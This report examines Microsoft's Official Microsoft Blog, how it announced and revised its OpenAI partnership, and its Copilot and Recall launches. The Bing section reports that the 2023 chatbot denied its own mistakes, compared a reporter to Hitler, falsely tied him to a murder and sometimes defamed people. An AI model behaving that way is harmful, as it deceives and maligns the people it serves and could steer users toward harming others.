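# The Official Microsoft Blog as a channel for Microsoft's AI strategy

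## What the Official Microsoft Blog is and what it publishes

The Official Microsoft Blog is Microsoft's main corporate blog. The company's corporate communications department runs it and publishes company-wide news there, including product launches, business deals, new data centres, reorganisations and leadership changes. Much of that news now concerns artificial intelligence. Microsoft uses the blog to set out the terms of its partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and to promote Copilot, its brand for the AI assistants in its search, office, Windows and coding products. Its executives have also written often about agents recently, which are AI systems that use tools and accounts to carry out tasks in several steps.

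Microsoft also publishes on many other sites, and writers mix them up. The 2019 announcement of the first big OpenAI deal and the foreword to Microsoft's 2023 proposals for governing AI both appeared elsewhere, though people often credit them to the blog.

### Origins and bylines

Microsoft started the blog in the first week of January 2010 as part of a redesign of its press site, which had been called PressPass for a decade and was renamed the Microsoft News Center. Microsoft (2010) described the News Center as new on 6 January, and Microsoft's directory of team blogs lists "The Microsoft Blog" among its additions for January 2010. Until then, the company as a whole had no blog, though nearly every big product team had one.

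Microsoft's corporate vice president for corporate communications signed the founding post. This was almost certainly Frank X. Shaw, since Shaw (2012) used the same title two years later. He wrote that the News Center would report what Microsoft was doing and the blog would give what its people thought, making it "the opinion section for the News Center". He expected a post or two a day at first, hoped to open comments later, and promised that writers would sign their posts.

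For some years the blog was busy and miscellaneous. It began on TechNet, Microsoft's site for IT professionals, where an employee pointed readers to it in Microsoft's *New Year, New Blog*. Microsoft published 41 posts there between 2 May and 11 July 2014, more than the blog carried in all of 2025. Their subjects included Xbox games, the Surface tablet, a robot made of Lego and a spelling bee.

The promise about signatures lapsed as well. Signed posts now have an executive's name and job title at the top, while unsigned ones have "Microsoft Corporate Blogs" in place of the name, though a particular person often wrote them. Technology Record's *Issue 36* (2025) quoted the unsigned announcement of CoreAI, a new engineering division, as the words of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. A copy of the blog's feed at Telkom University shows that the unsigned post of 6 July 2026 is a memo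 to staff from Amy Coleman, the chief people officer, about job cuts. "Your AI Companion", unsigned on the blog in April 2025, appears to be an essay that Mustafa Suleyman, head of the Microsoft AI division, posted on a personal site the same day under the title *Celebrating 50 years of Microsoft and our AI future* (2025).

Bylines also change after publication. In 2014 the TechNet site credited a post about the hiring of a chief economist to Harry Shum, then an executive vice president, but the post now carries Microsoft's corporate byline. The archive also lists Judson Althoff as "CEO, Microsoft Commercial Business" on a post from January 2025. Nadella didn't give him that job until that October, as Mohamed (2025) reported in *Microsoft Appoints Althoff as New CEO for Commercial Business*, and an older copy of the Microsoft front page gives his title at the time, chief commercial officer.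 The archive's bylines therefore may not show the job an author held when a post was published.

### The sites around it

The Official Microsoft Blog is most easily confused with Microsoft On the Issues, the company's public-policy blog. The same communications department set up both blogs, and they share a web domain. On the Issues is older, and Microsoft's *BlogMS Weekly Articles Published* (2009) lists posts from it in September 2009. Microsoft later described the Official Microsoft Blog as covering "top-level news from the company" and On the Issues as covering public policy and citizenship. That division has roughly held. In early 2025, Microsoft used On the Issues to write about its legislative agenda in Washington State, abusive AI-generated content and European trade. The byline "Microsoft Corporate Blogs" appears on both blogs, so it does not show which one published a text.

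On the Issues is where Brad Smith writes. Smith is Microsoft's vice chair and president, and the company's chief public voice on regulation. Smith's foreword to *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, the policy report that Microsoft published on 25 May 2023, appeared there and not on the Official Microsoft Blog. (The blueprint is the source of the term "safety brake", meaning a mechanism that lets people slow or stop an AI system in control of critical infrastructure.)

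The two blogs sometimes cover the same event for different audiences. On 18 September 2025, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, wrote on the Official Microsoft Blog about the engineering of "the world's most powerful AI datacenter". The same day, Smith wrote about the local politics in "Made in Wisconsin", a post for On the Issues.

The News Center, now called Source, is Microsoft's press site. It holds press releases and collects items from the company's other outlets, including social media posts, which is one way readers lose track of where a text first appeared. Source listed 96 items for March 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), while the Official Microsoft Blog published three. Microsoft announced its July 2019 investment in OpenAI through a News Center press release. The person most likely to have blogged about it was Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, but his Microsoft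 author page lists only five posts, none of them about the deal. The latest, from 22 September 2020, announces an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, although Scott continued to have a role in the partnership after that.

Microsoft mostly publishes product news on its product blogs. It relaunched the Windows blog with *Welcome to Our New Blog* (2008), more than a year before the company-wide blog existed. The Windows blog now carries posts such as notices of test versions, including one on 14 May 2026. Azure, the cloud business that rents out computing power and access to AI models, also has its own blog. Microsoft sometimes publishes the same text on more than one blog, as it did when it posted its January 2025 statement on OpenAI on both the Azure blog and the main one.

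Suleyman's division publishes on a separate Microsoft AI site. "Towards Humanist Superintelligence", an essay giving Microsoft's views on very capable AI, came out there on 6 November 2025. Microsoft (2025) linked to it from Source, but it is not in the Official Microsoft Blog's archive.

Nadella, Microsoft's chairman and chief executive, has gone furthest from the corporate site by opening a personal blog, "sn scratchpad", on 29 December 2025. ThePrint described a plain template on GitHub Pages, a free publishing tool that Microsoft owns, with links to Nadella's social media profiles but no name on the page. The first post was an essay about the year ahead, and TechSpot noted that it had nothing to do with new software or quarterly results. Nadella wanted people to stop arguing over "slop", the popular word for low-quality AI output, and think about how people live with what he called "cognitive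 amplifier tools". Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella really wants you to stop calling AI "slop"* (2026) was critical of the essay, partly because it did not address customers' complaints about Windows, Xbox and Surface.

### What it published in 2025 and 2026

The Official Microsoft Blog's 2025 archive lists 32 posts, the first on 13 January and the last on 18 November. The pace was slow that year, and no month had more than April's six posts. The 2026 archive listed 33 posts by 1 September, and the front page shows 12 more between 16 September and 12 November.

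The table below sorts 73 of these posts by title. For 2025, it covers the four archive pages and takes two March titles from an old copy of the front page. For 2026, it combines the archive with the blog's front-page, author and subject lists, but leaves out four posts published between February and June. The autumn figure is a minimum because front-page lists omit some posts. One Microsoft list from 2025 lacks two posts that are in the archive.

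| Main subject | 2025 | 2026, to 12 November |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI and cloud products | 16 | 22 |
| Personnel and organisation | 5 | 6 |
| Infrastructure (data centres, chips) | 2 | 5 |
| Deals with AI developers | 4 | 2 |
| Security | 1 | 2 |
| Public policy | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 41 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Four posts on "sovereign" cloud services, which Microsoft sells to governments and companies that want local control of their data, count here as commercial, though European politics is a large part of why customers want them. The one policy post, from September 2026, sets out Microsoft's commitments on AI in schools. "Other" includes quantum computing, accessibility, sustainability and the company's fiftieth anniversary. Reclassifying a handful of posts would not change the overall finding that Microsoft uses the blog mainly to sell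 AI to businesses.

Althoff, who runs commercial sales, signed 11 of the 73 posts, more than any other individual. Guthrie signed five, mostly on data centres and chips, and Alysa Taylor, a marketing chief, signed four. Nadella, Scott and Smith signed none, though some of the unsigned posts are Nadella's memos.

Eighteen of the posts counted are unsigned and appear under Microsoft's corporate byline. Nine of them concern personnel or company structure, and six concern agreements with AI developers. Five of those six are partnership posts, meaning announcements or joint statements on the terms of Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. The sixth announced deals with Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. No executive signed a post about the OpenAI contract in 2025 or 2026, whereas Scott signed the one about GPT-3 in 2020. The corporate byline suits the recent posts because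 they are negotiated texts. They cover matters such as exclusivity, which reserves OpenAI's computing business, its technology licence or the sale of its models for Microsoft. They also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as people across most tasks but has its own definition in the contracts.

None of the 73 titles published on Microsoft's main corporate blog over nearly two years is mainly about AI safety or AI regulation. A few come close. In November 2025 Charlie Bell, then head of security, warned of "double agents", and in October 2026 Bell's successor, Hayete Gallot, wrote about "securing the agentic insider". Both titles present the danger as a cybersecurity problem for customers. Taylor's "Scaling AI value without losing control", from November 2026, is billed as lessons from businesses that use AI. Titles don't show everything a post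 covers, and a product launch post can include a long passage on safeguards.

This is probably mainly because safety and regulation belong on On the Issues. But Smith, Microsoft's best-known advocate of AI rules, was also writing mostly about other subjects. Of the 12 posts on Microsoft's author page for Smith from September 2025 to June 2026, five are about investments and data centres in Britain, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Others deal with jobs, AI skills and the uneven spread of AI use. One concerns the UK's competition authority, but it is about the cloud market. Even a post written with Natasha Crampton, who is in charge of responsible AI (Microsoft's name for its internal principles, rules and reviews for AI products), is about the gap between countries and people who use AI and those who don't. Other people also write for On the Issues, so this does not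 mean Microsoft had stopped discussing AI regulation.

### Corporate posts as evidence

A post on a blog like this is very good evidence of what the company was willing to say in public on a given date. Executives and communications staff stand behind the wording, and customers, investors and regulators can hold Microsoft to it. A post may also be the best public source for the terms of a deal when the contract itself is not public.

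The blog is a much weaker source on results. Shaw's January 2012 post, which lists many impressive figures, now ends with an editor's note correcting a reference to Office 365. The 80 million users it cited were users of a whole group of Microsoft's online office services. Microsoft did at least flag that change. It also retitled Taylor's April 2025 collection of customer success stories at some point, so it is safest to give the access date when quoting the blog.

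Motives are even harder to establish, since a company rarely publishes its unflattering reasons. PPC Land compared Nadella's essay on slop with a report from the day before in The Information, a technology news site. According to that report, Nadella had told managers that Copilot "doesn't really work" and was "not smart". Both statements may have been sincere, but someone who read only the essay would have a poor idea of what was worrying him that week.

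On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly said that nothing in the news "in any way changes the terms" of their relationship. On 27 April, Microsoft announced an amended agreement. This does not make the February statement false, because that statement was only about that day's announcements, but a customer planning around the existing terms could easily have taken it to mean they would stay the same.

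## How Microsoft announced and revised its OpenAI partnership

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement several times since 2019, and Microsoft's announcements are the main public source for the terms. Early announcements describe an alliance to build AGI, while later ones read more like contract summaries. Readers can now check some of Microsoft's statements against its financial filings and against internal emails from two lawsuits.

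### Building up exclusivity, 2019 to 2023

Microsoft (2019) announced the first deal in a News Center press release on 22 July 2019. It would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which would move its services to Azure and work there towards AGI. Microsoft called this an "exclusive computing partnership" in the headline, and would also be the "preferred partner" for selling OpenAI's technology. In its own post that day, OpenAI (2019) said more explicitly that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider, and added that it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Greg Brockman, the co-founder who signed the post, wrote that the obvious alternative was to build a product, but "that would mean changing our focus".

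Neither company mentioned how much control Microsoft was getting. That came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and named Microsoft as a co-defendant. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change of structure. Investors in the for-profit arm voted on these in proportion to their investment, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had an effective veto. GeekWire reported from the trial that Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had never rejected a request.

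In the press release, Microsoft called safe and trustworthy AI "a critical reason the companies chose to partner together", but its executives gave each other different reasons. In June 2019 Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training AI models, and that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. The email became public, with heavy redactions, through the US antitrust case against Google. According to Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella copied in the finance chief, Amy Hood, and replied that this was "why I want us to do this".

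Hood expected most of the profit to come from Azure. OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was meant to protect its nonprofit mission, but she wrote that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. A year earlier, Scott had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew that it was planning a "closed, for profit thing". He testified in 2026 that he had been thinking of Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member, and that Hoffman turned out to be investing in the for-profit arm.

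Microsoft's next announcement was Scott's post about GPT-3, published on the Official Microsoft Blog that September (Microsoft, 2020). Microsoft announced an exclusive licence in the headline, but OpenAI would go on selling access to GPT-3 through its own API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out. Scott acknowledged this near the end of the post but did not say which rights were exclusive. Musk tweeted that the deal seemed "like the opposite of open". According to notes of a meeting that October, Microsoft executives discussed the impression that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella thought Musk's view deserved some attention.

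In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to another $2 billion in OpenAI. GeekWire found that Microsoft did not disclose this until January 2023, so anyone relying on the blog would have missed the investment for almost two years. Even then, Microsoft only referred in passing to "previous investments in 2019 and 2021".

That January 2023 post announced the "third phase" of the partnership, a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" that GeekWire put at $10 billion. The partnership was then at its most exclusive, with Azure set to run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. Microsoft would also put OpenAI's models into its own products, later including Copilot. The post does not mention the anxiety behind the spending. In an April 2022 internal email, Nadella feared that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Nadella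 feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'*, which also reported that Microsoft had projected a $92 billion return.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board and got only a few minutes' warning. Nadella responded three times in five days in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023). On the first day he wrote that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" and was committed to interim chief executive Mira Murati and her team. On 19 November he wrote that he was "extremely excited" that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new research team. By 21 November Altman was returning to OpenAI, and Nadella wrote that he was "encouraged by the changes to the OpenAI board".

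Microsoft left all three statements on one page, which makes its public changes of position easier to follow than its private preparations. It had prepared the paperwork for a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella later testified that hiring them "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse.

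Nadella's public statement welcoming the new board left out even more, including that he had helped to choose it. Altman had been texting Nadella, Scott and Smith about who should sit on the board. Nadella answered "No" to one candidate, and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to another. GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto", which is fair, though the veto had limits. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board even though Smith thought he was "too risky".

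### Loosening the terms in 2025

Microsoft began its January 2025 post by reassuring readers that the "key elements" of the partnership would stay in place until 2030, including Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's technology, revenue sharing in both directions and the exclusivity of OpenAI's API on Azure. The biggest change, announced near the end, was that a right of first refusal replaced Microsoft's exclusive claim on new computing capacity, so OpenAI could go to another supplier if Microsoft turned the business down. Microsoft had also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training.

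On 11 September 2025 the two companies signed a non-binding memorandum on a bigger revision. Microsoft announced it in a three-sentence joint statement that gave no terms. The memorandum allowed 45 days to settle the details, and the companies announced the finished agreement on 28 October, 47 days after signing it.

Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) published the same text that day to mark OpenAI's conversion of its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. After the conversion, Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The percentage is on an "as-converted diluted basis", which counts every claim that could turn into a share. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the figure would have been 32.5%.

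Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's future computing business, in effect exchanging it for OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Neither company gave a timetable for the spending.

The AGI terms were the most unusual part. Under the earlier contract, OpenAI's board alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft then risked losing access to any later models. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reported that reaching a set level of profit could have the same effect, and that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI itself. From October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration. AGI would then have had these effects:

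- Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive, and neither would Azure's hold on the API.
- The revenue share would end.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would lose in 2030 in any case. These "research" rights also covered models that OpenAI built only for internal use.

Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's products and other models until 2032 whatever happened. The licence included models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to computing-power thresholds set well above the size of the leading systems of the day.

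OpenAI gained some freedom too. It could develop products with other companies, run anything except its API on any cloud, and sell API access to US national security customers whichever cloud those customers used. It could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain "capability criteria". Microsoft's licence did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware.

This is by far the most detailed of the posts, but it has large gaps. Microsoft did not publish the contract's definition of AGI, explain who would choose the panel, give a figure for the revenue share, or describe the guardrails. The definition is the most serious omission because so much of the agreement depended on it.

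### February and April 2026

The February 2026 joint statement came out as OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. It said that nothing had changed between Microsoft and OpenAI, and listed specific terms that remained in place. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and the revenue share stayed the same. Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests, and OpenAI's own products would continue to run on Azure. The definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were also unchanged.

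The companies now described Microsoft's API exclusivity as "stateless", a word Microsoft had not used in October. This limit leaves room for a rival cloud to sell services that keep a memory. The companies also said that the revenue share had "always" included money from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, which Microsoft had not mentioned in its earlier posts.

Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft announced changes to almost everything on that list:

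- The licence still ran to 2032 but was now non-exclusive.
- Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap that the companies did not disclose.
- OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. They would still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to.

The February assurance about OpenAI's own products is still partly true, because Azure gets them first. Azure lost its exclusivity on the API, however, and GeekWire reported that Amazon moved quickly to offer OpenAI's models. The companies did not say in February whether they were already renegotiating.

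The April post does not use the word AGI and alludes to it only in the phrase that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". GeekWire explained that the companies had removed a clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models. The October agreement had already removed most of that risk by covering models made after AGI. By April, Microsoft still stood to lose its exclusivity, its revenue share and its access to research methods.

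Nadella responded that Microsoft would "exploit" the new deal. According to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*, Microsoft does not need exclusivity to keep using OpenAI's models in its products. The April agreement appears to be the latest revision as of early December 2026.

| Announcement | Cloud | Technology licence | Revenue share | AGI | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
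| July 2019 | "Exclusive computing partnership" | Microsoft is "preferred partner" for sales | Not mentioned | The purpose of the deal | "Front and center" |
| September 2020 | OpenAI's API runs on Azure | Exclusive, for GPT-3 | Not mentioned | OpenAI's mission | "Safe" AGI |
| January 2023 | Azure exclusive for everything | Microsoft will use the models in its products | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Closing paragraph |
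| November 2023 | Not mentioned | "Full access" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| January 2025 | API exclusive; first refusal on new capacity | Rights to use in products, to 2030 | Both ways, to 2030 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| September 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Shared commitment to safety" |
| October 2025 | API exclusive until AGI; no first refusal | To 2032; exclusive until AGI | Until panel verifies AGI | Panel verifies OpenAI's declaration | "Appropriate safety guardrails" |
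| February 2026 | Stateless APIs exclusive | Exclusive, "unchanged" | "Unchanged" | "Unchanged" | "Responsible development" only |
| April 2026 | Azure first, not exclusive | To 2032, non-exclusive | OpenAI pays to 2030, with a cap | Not named | Not mentioned |

### The shrinking safety language

Microsoft wrote less about safety as the terms of the partnership got more detailed. In 2019 Nadella promised to make AI widely available "while always keeping AI safety front and center". In 2023 Microsoft still ended its post with a full paragraph on safety. It cited OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and its own Responsible AI Standard, and predicted that they would help guide the industry. Later posts contained only occasional phrases about safety, and the April 2026 post left out even the usual mention of responsibility.

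Microsoft's announcements mentioned safety less as the sums grew, but their purpose and audience also changed, so the decline does not necessarily mean that Microsoft came to care less about safety. Microsoft used the 2019 release to introduce the partnership to the public, and the later posts to tell customers and investors which rights had changed. The decline was also uneven, since safety was missing in January 2025 but returned that September in a statement of only three sentences.

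A change from the 2019 wording is also weak evidence that Microsoft's priorities changed. The executives' emails from that summer are about Google, Azure and returns on investment, which suggests that the press release was never a good guide to those priorities. But Musk's lawyers selected many of the documents to support their case, so the emails can't show that nobody at Microsoft was worried about safety.

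The April 2026 post is harder to excuse because it covered changes to the October contract, whose terms included the guardrails and the expert panel. Microsoft should have explained there what became of them, but it did not say whether the panel still exists or whether the guardrails still apply. This omission matters more than a missing sentence about values because outsiders can't tell what safety conditions, if any, come with a licence that runs until 2032.

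### How much Microsoft depends on OpenAI

Microsoft has never used these posts to say how much revenue it gets from OpenAI, but its financial filings show that the amount is large. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported $10 billion for the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from either Xbox or search and advertising. In the previous financial year, OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion, an average of about $6 billion a quarter.

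Within the AI business the share is much higher. 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, estimated that OpenAI might account for 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue that year. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, saw this concentration as a big risk. The 70% is rough because Microsoft had published only an annualised figure for AI revenue, so 陆 had to estimate the year's total, at about $34 billion. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong for OpenAI's share to fall below half. Wetter testified that Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, would be "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026.

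Microsoft has been investing in other AI developers and building more models of its own. In November 2025, three weeks after the big OpenAI agreement, it announced the deals with Anthropic and Nvidia, which included an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic. That stake produced a gain of $3.2 billion in the quarter to June 2026, according to 陆. Microsoft has also invested in Mistral, a French AI developer. In June 2026, it released seven of its own models, for uses such as coding, image editing and speech. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, connected these models to Microsoft's new freedom to compete with OpenAI. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reported another batch in November.

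All this makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI's models, but does much less to reduce its dependence on revenue from OpenAI. Microsoft can use in-house models in its products, but they won't make up for losing a customer that has agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services. Microsoft also has to collect the money, and at the end of June 2026 OpenAI owed it $6 billion.

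## How Microsoft launched Copilot and AI agents

Microsoft built Copilot on models it licensed from OpenAI and introduced it in four major launch posts on the Official Microsoft Blog between February 2023 and May 2024. Two of the products soon had problems. The Bing chatbot insulted users within days of its launch, and researchers found security flaws in Recall, a Windows feature, before it shipped. Microsoft announced its fixes for both on other blogs. From 2025, it wrote mostly for businesses adopting agents and treated safety largely as a matter of security.

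### The AI-powered Bing, February 2023

Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, signed the first launch post on 7 February 2023. Microsoft (2023) estimated that half of the world's 10 billion daily searches went unanswered, and introduced a search engine that could also summarise web pages, chat and draft text. The search engine ran on a new OpenAI model that Mehdi described as more powerful than ChatGPT and "even faster, more accurate and more capable".

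Near the end, Mehdi spent two short paragraphs on safety, writing that Microsoft and OpenAI had been "intentional in implementing safeguards to defend against harmful content" and that their teams were working on problems such as misinformation and discriminatory content. He didn't warn that answers could be false, although Microsoft knew this and admitted it elsewhere. O'Brien's *Is Bing too belligerent?* quoted Jordi Ribas, a Bing vice president, who said Microsoft had obtained OpenAI's technology more than a year earlier and found it too inaccurate for search. Ribas said that even in November 2022 it "still was not at the level that we needed".

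O'Brien, a reporter for the Associated Press, described a long exchange in which the chatbot denied its past mistakes, compared the reporter to Hitler, and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. Microsoft responded on 15 February with *The new Bing & Edge*, published on Bing Blogs, the search engine's own site. It explained that chats of "15 or more questions" could confuse the model, which also tended to reflect the tone of a user's prompts. This could lead to "a style we didn't intend", though Microsoft said most testers wouldn't run into it.

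Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told O'Brien it was "disingenuous" to call this a matter of tone, because the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. The figure of 15 questions also looks doubtful, because the AP had received defensive replies after only a handful. A few days later, in a second Bing Blogs post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft may have wanted a margin of safety, but a limit of five fits the AP's experience better than Microsoft's figure of 15.

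None of this appeared on the Official Microsoft Blog, where Microsoft lists no Bing posts between 7 and 22 February. On 22 February, Mehdi announced in Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* that Bing was coming to phones and Skype, and reported that 71% of testers had given it a "thumbs up". That rating was for search and answers. The problems were in chat, but Mehdi mentioned neither the hostile replies nor the new limits. The same day, the Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023) reported that Bing had also begun refusing to answer questions about how it worked.

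Microsoft's most candid account was a separate paper on responsible AI, *The new Bing* (2023), last updated in April. It described how testers had attacked GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing, from late summer 2022. They tested the model without added safeguards to find out what harm it could do. Despite this testing, Microsoft learned only during the public preview that very long chats went wrong, a problem it called "conversational drift". The company also acknowledged that Bing could make claims its sources did not support, particularly about calculations, financial data, dates and prices.

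On 4 May, Microsoft (2023) dropped the waiting list and reported more than half a billion chats in 90 days. It repeated much of February's wording on safeguards and argued that "innovating and learning in the open is part of a responsible approach". The argument has some merit, since the public preview exposed a fault that months of internal testing had not. But users deserved a clearer warning in the launch post that invited them to try it. A copy of that post from August 2026 still has no note about the errors, the hostile replies or the limits.

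### Copilot at work and as a single brand

In a post on 16 March 2023, Jared Spataro introduced Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs that would draft documents, summarise meetings and answer questions from a company's own files. Microsoft was more open about errors than it had been with Bing five weeks earlier. Spataro wrote that "Sometimes Copilot will be right, other times usefully wrong" (Microsoft, 2023). He weakened this admission by adding that Copilot would "always put you further ahead", which is unlikely to hold when nobody notices a wrong figure.

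He was much more specific about data, saying that Microsoft would not train the language models on customers' data or prompts. Copilot would show employees only material they already had permission to see and would inherit the customer's existing security and compliance rules. These promises are useful, but they depend on the customer having set its permissions properly. If a salary spreadsheet is open to the whole company by mistake, a good search assistant makes it easier for employees to find.

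In a section on responsible AI, Spataro wrote that reviewers from several disciplines examined Microsoft's systems for possible harms, and that Copilot would note its limitations, link to sources and prompt users to check its work. As evidence of benefits, he cited a survey of users' impressions of a different product, GitHub Copilot, in which 88% said they were more productive with the programming assistant.

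Mehdi brought Microsoft's assistants together under one name on 21 September 2023. Microsoft (2023) presented Copilot as an "everyday AI companion" across Windows, Microsoft 365, Edge and Bing, "with your privacy and security at the forefront". The few concrete measures were that Bing would add an invisible watermark to the images it generated and that users could stop it from using their chat history to personalise answers. Mehdi didn't mention errors, although the Bing episode had happened seven months earlier. Microsoft updated the post that November to say that Bing Chat was now called Copilot.

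### Recall, May 2024

On 20 May 2024, Mehdi announced Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a chip for running AI models on the machine. *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* also described Recall, a feature that takes regular snapshots of the screen and makes them searchable. Mehdi compared it to "having photographic memory".

Mehdi promised that snapshots would stay on the computer and that users could delete them, pause Recall or exclude particular apps. He wrote that users were "always in control with privacy you can trust". He did not explain how Recall would protect the snapshots from malicious software, and the section on responsible AI consisted of two sentences and a link.

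According to a summary by Willison (2024) in *1st June 2024*, security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that Recall extracted the text from each screenshot and stored it in a standard database on the user's computer. Malware could therefore steal a searchable record of someone's activity by taking a single file. Beaumont tried this with an off-the-shelf data-stealing program, which Microsoft's security software detected but did not stop in time. GB News' *Windows 11 feature that takes thousands of screenshots of your PC* reported that Microsoft had told media outlets a hacker could not extract the data remotely, a claim Beaumont disputed. Keeping data on the device protects it from leaks in the cloud but does little against an attacker who already has access to the device.

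Microsoft first published its correction, *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), on the Windows Experience Blog on 7 June. The company turned Recall off by default, required users to prove their identity before searching, and encrypted the search database. Pavan Davuluri, the Windows executive who wrote the post, attributed the changes to "a clear signal" from customers and did not name any researcher or flaw. On 13 June, Microsoft added that Recall would miss the 18 June launch and go first to volunteer testers.

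The redesign took months. In September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), again on a Windows blog, explained that Recall would process snapshots inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even an administrator cannot read. Users could also remove Recall completely, and an outside security company had tested it. The post names threats and gives a specific defence for each, which makes it a far better account of a product's risks than anything in the launch posts. The first testers got Recall on 22 November, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024).

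Microsoft did edit the launch post this time, adding an editor's note dated 17 June 2024 that "information about the Recall feature was updated". But it left in the promise of a preview "starting June 18", a plan it had abandoned four days before the edit, and it did not mention the security objections or the redesign.

The redesign did not end the argument over Recall. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, from September 2026, reported that a researcher who had broken the original version had also got into the new one, using an ordinary Windows login and without breaking the encryption. Microsoft replied that Recall was working as designed. In 2024, however, it had written that the new design restricted malware that tries to "ride along" when a user signs in, so an attack through an ordinary login deserves a fuller answer. TechRadar's *'Literally never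 in my life wanted a tool like Recall'* reported that by October 2026 Microsoft was testing a more limited alternative called Context Vault.

### Fewer consumer promises, more business customers

Copilot has not done as well with consumers as Mehdi's posts predicted. Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* concluded in 2026 that Microsoft had little to show for the initiative. James Howell, who runs Windows marketing, said its adoption was the fastest he had seen for a new kind of hardware, but wouldn't give exact numbers. The research firm Omdia expected AI PCs to make up 55% of computers shipped in 2026, up from 42.5%. Shipments don't measure how many buyers wanted the AI features, however. According to The BL:UF, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall that September.

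Microsoft has often reported how many people have access to its AI products rather than how many use them. In the September 2023 post, for example, Mehdi reported that 160 million people "now have access" to the business version of Bing Chat, because it came free with software they already had.

By May 2026 Microsoft was removing Copilot from some products. Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026) reported that Asha Sharma, the head of Xbox, had announced the end of Copilot on Xbox in an X post that later disappeared. Microsoft had also changed Copilot's leadership in March, two years after announcing in an unsigned post on the Official Microsoft Blog that Suleyman was joining the company to lead Copilot.

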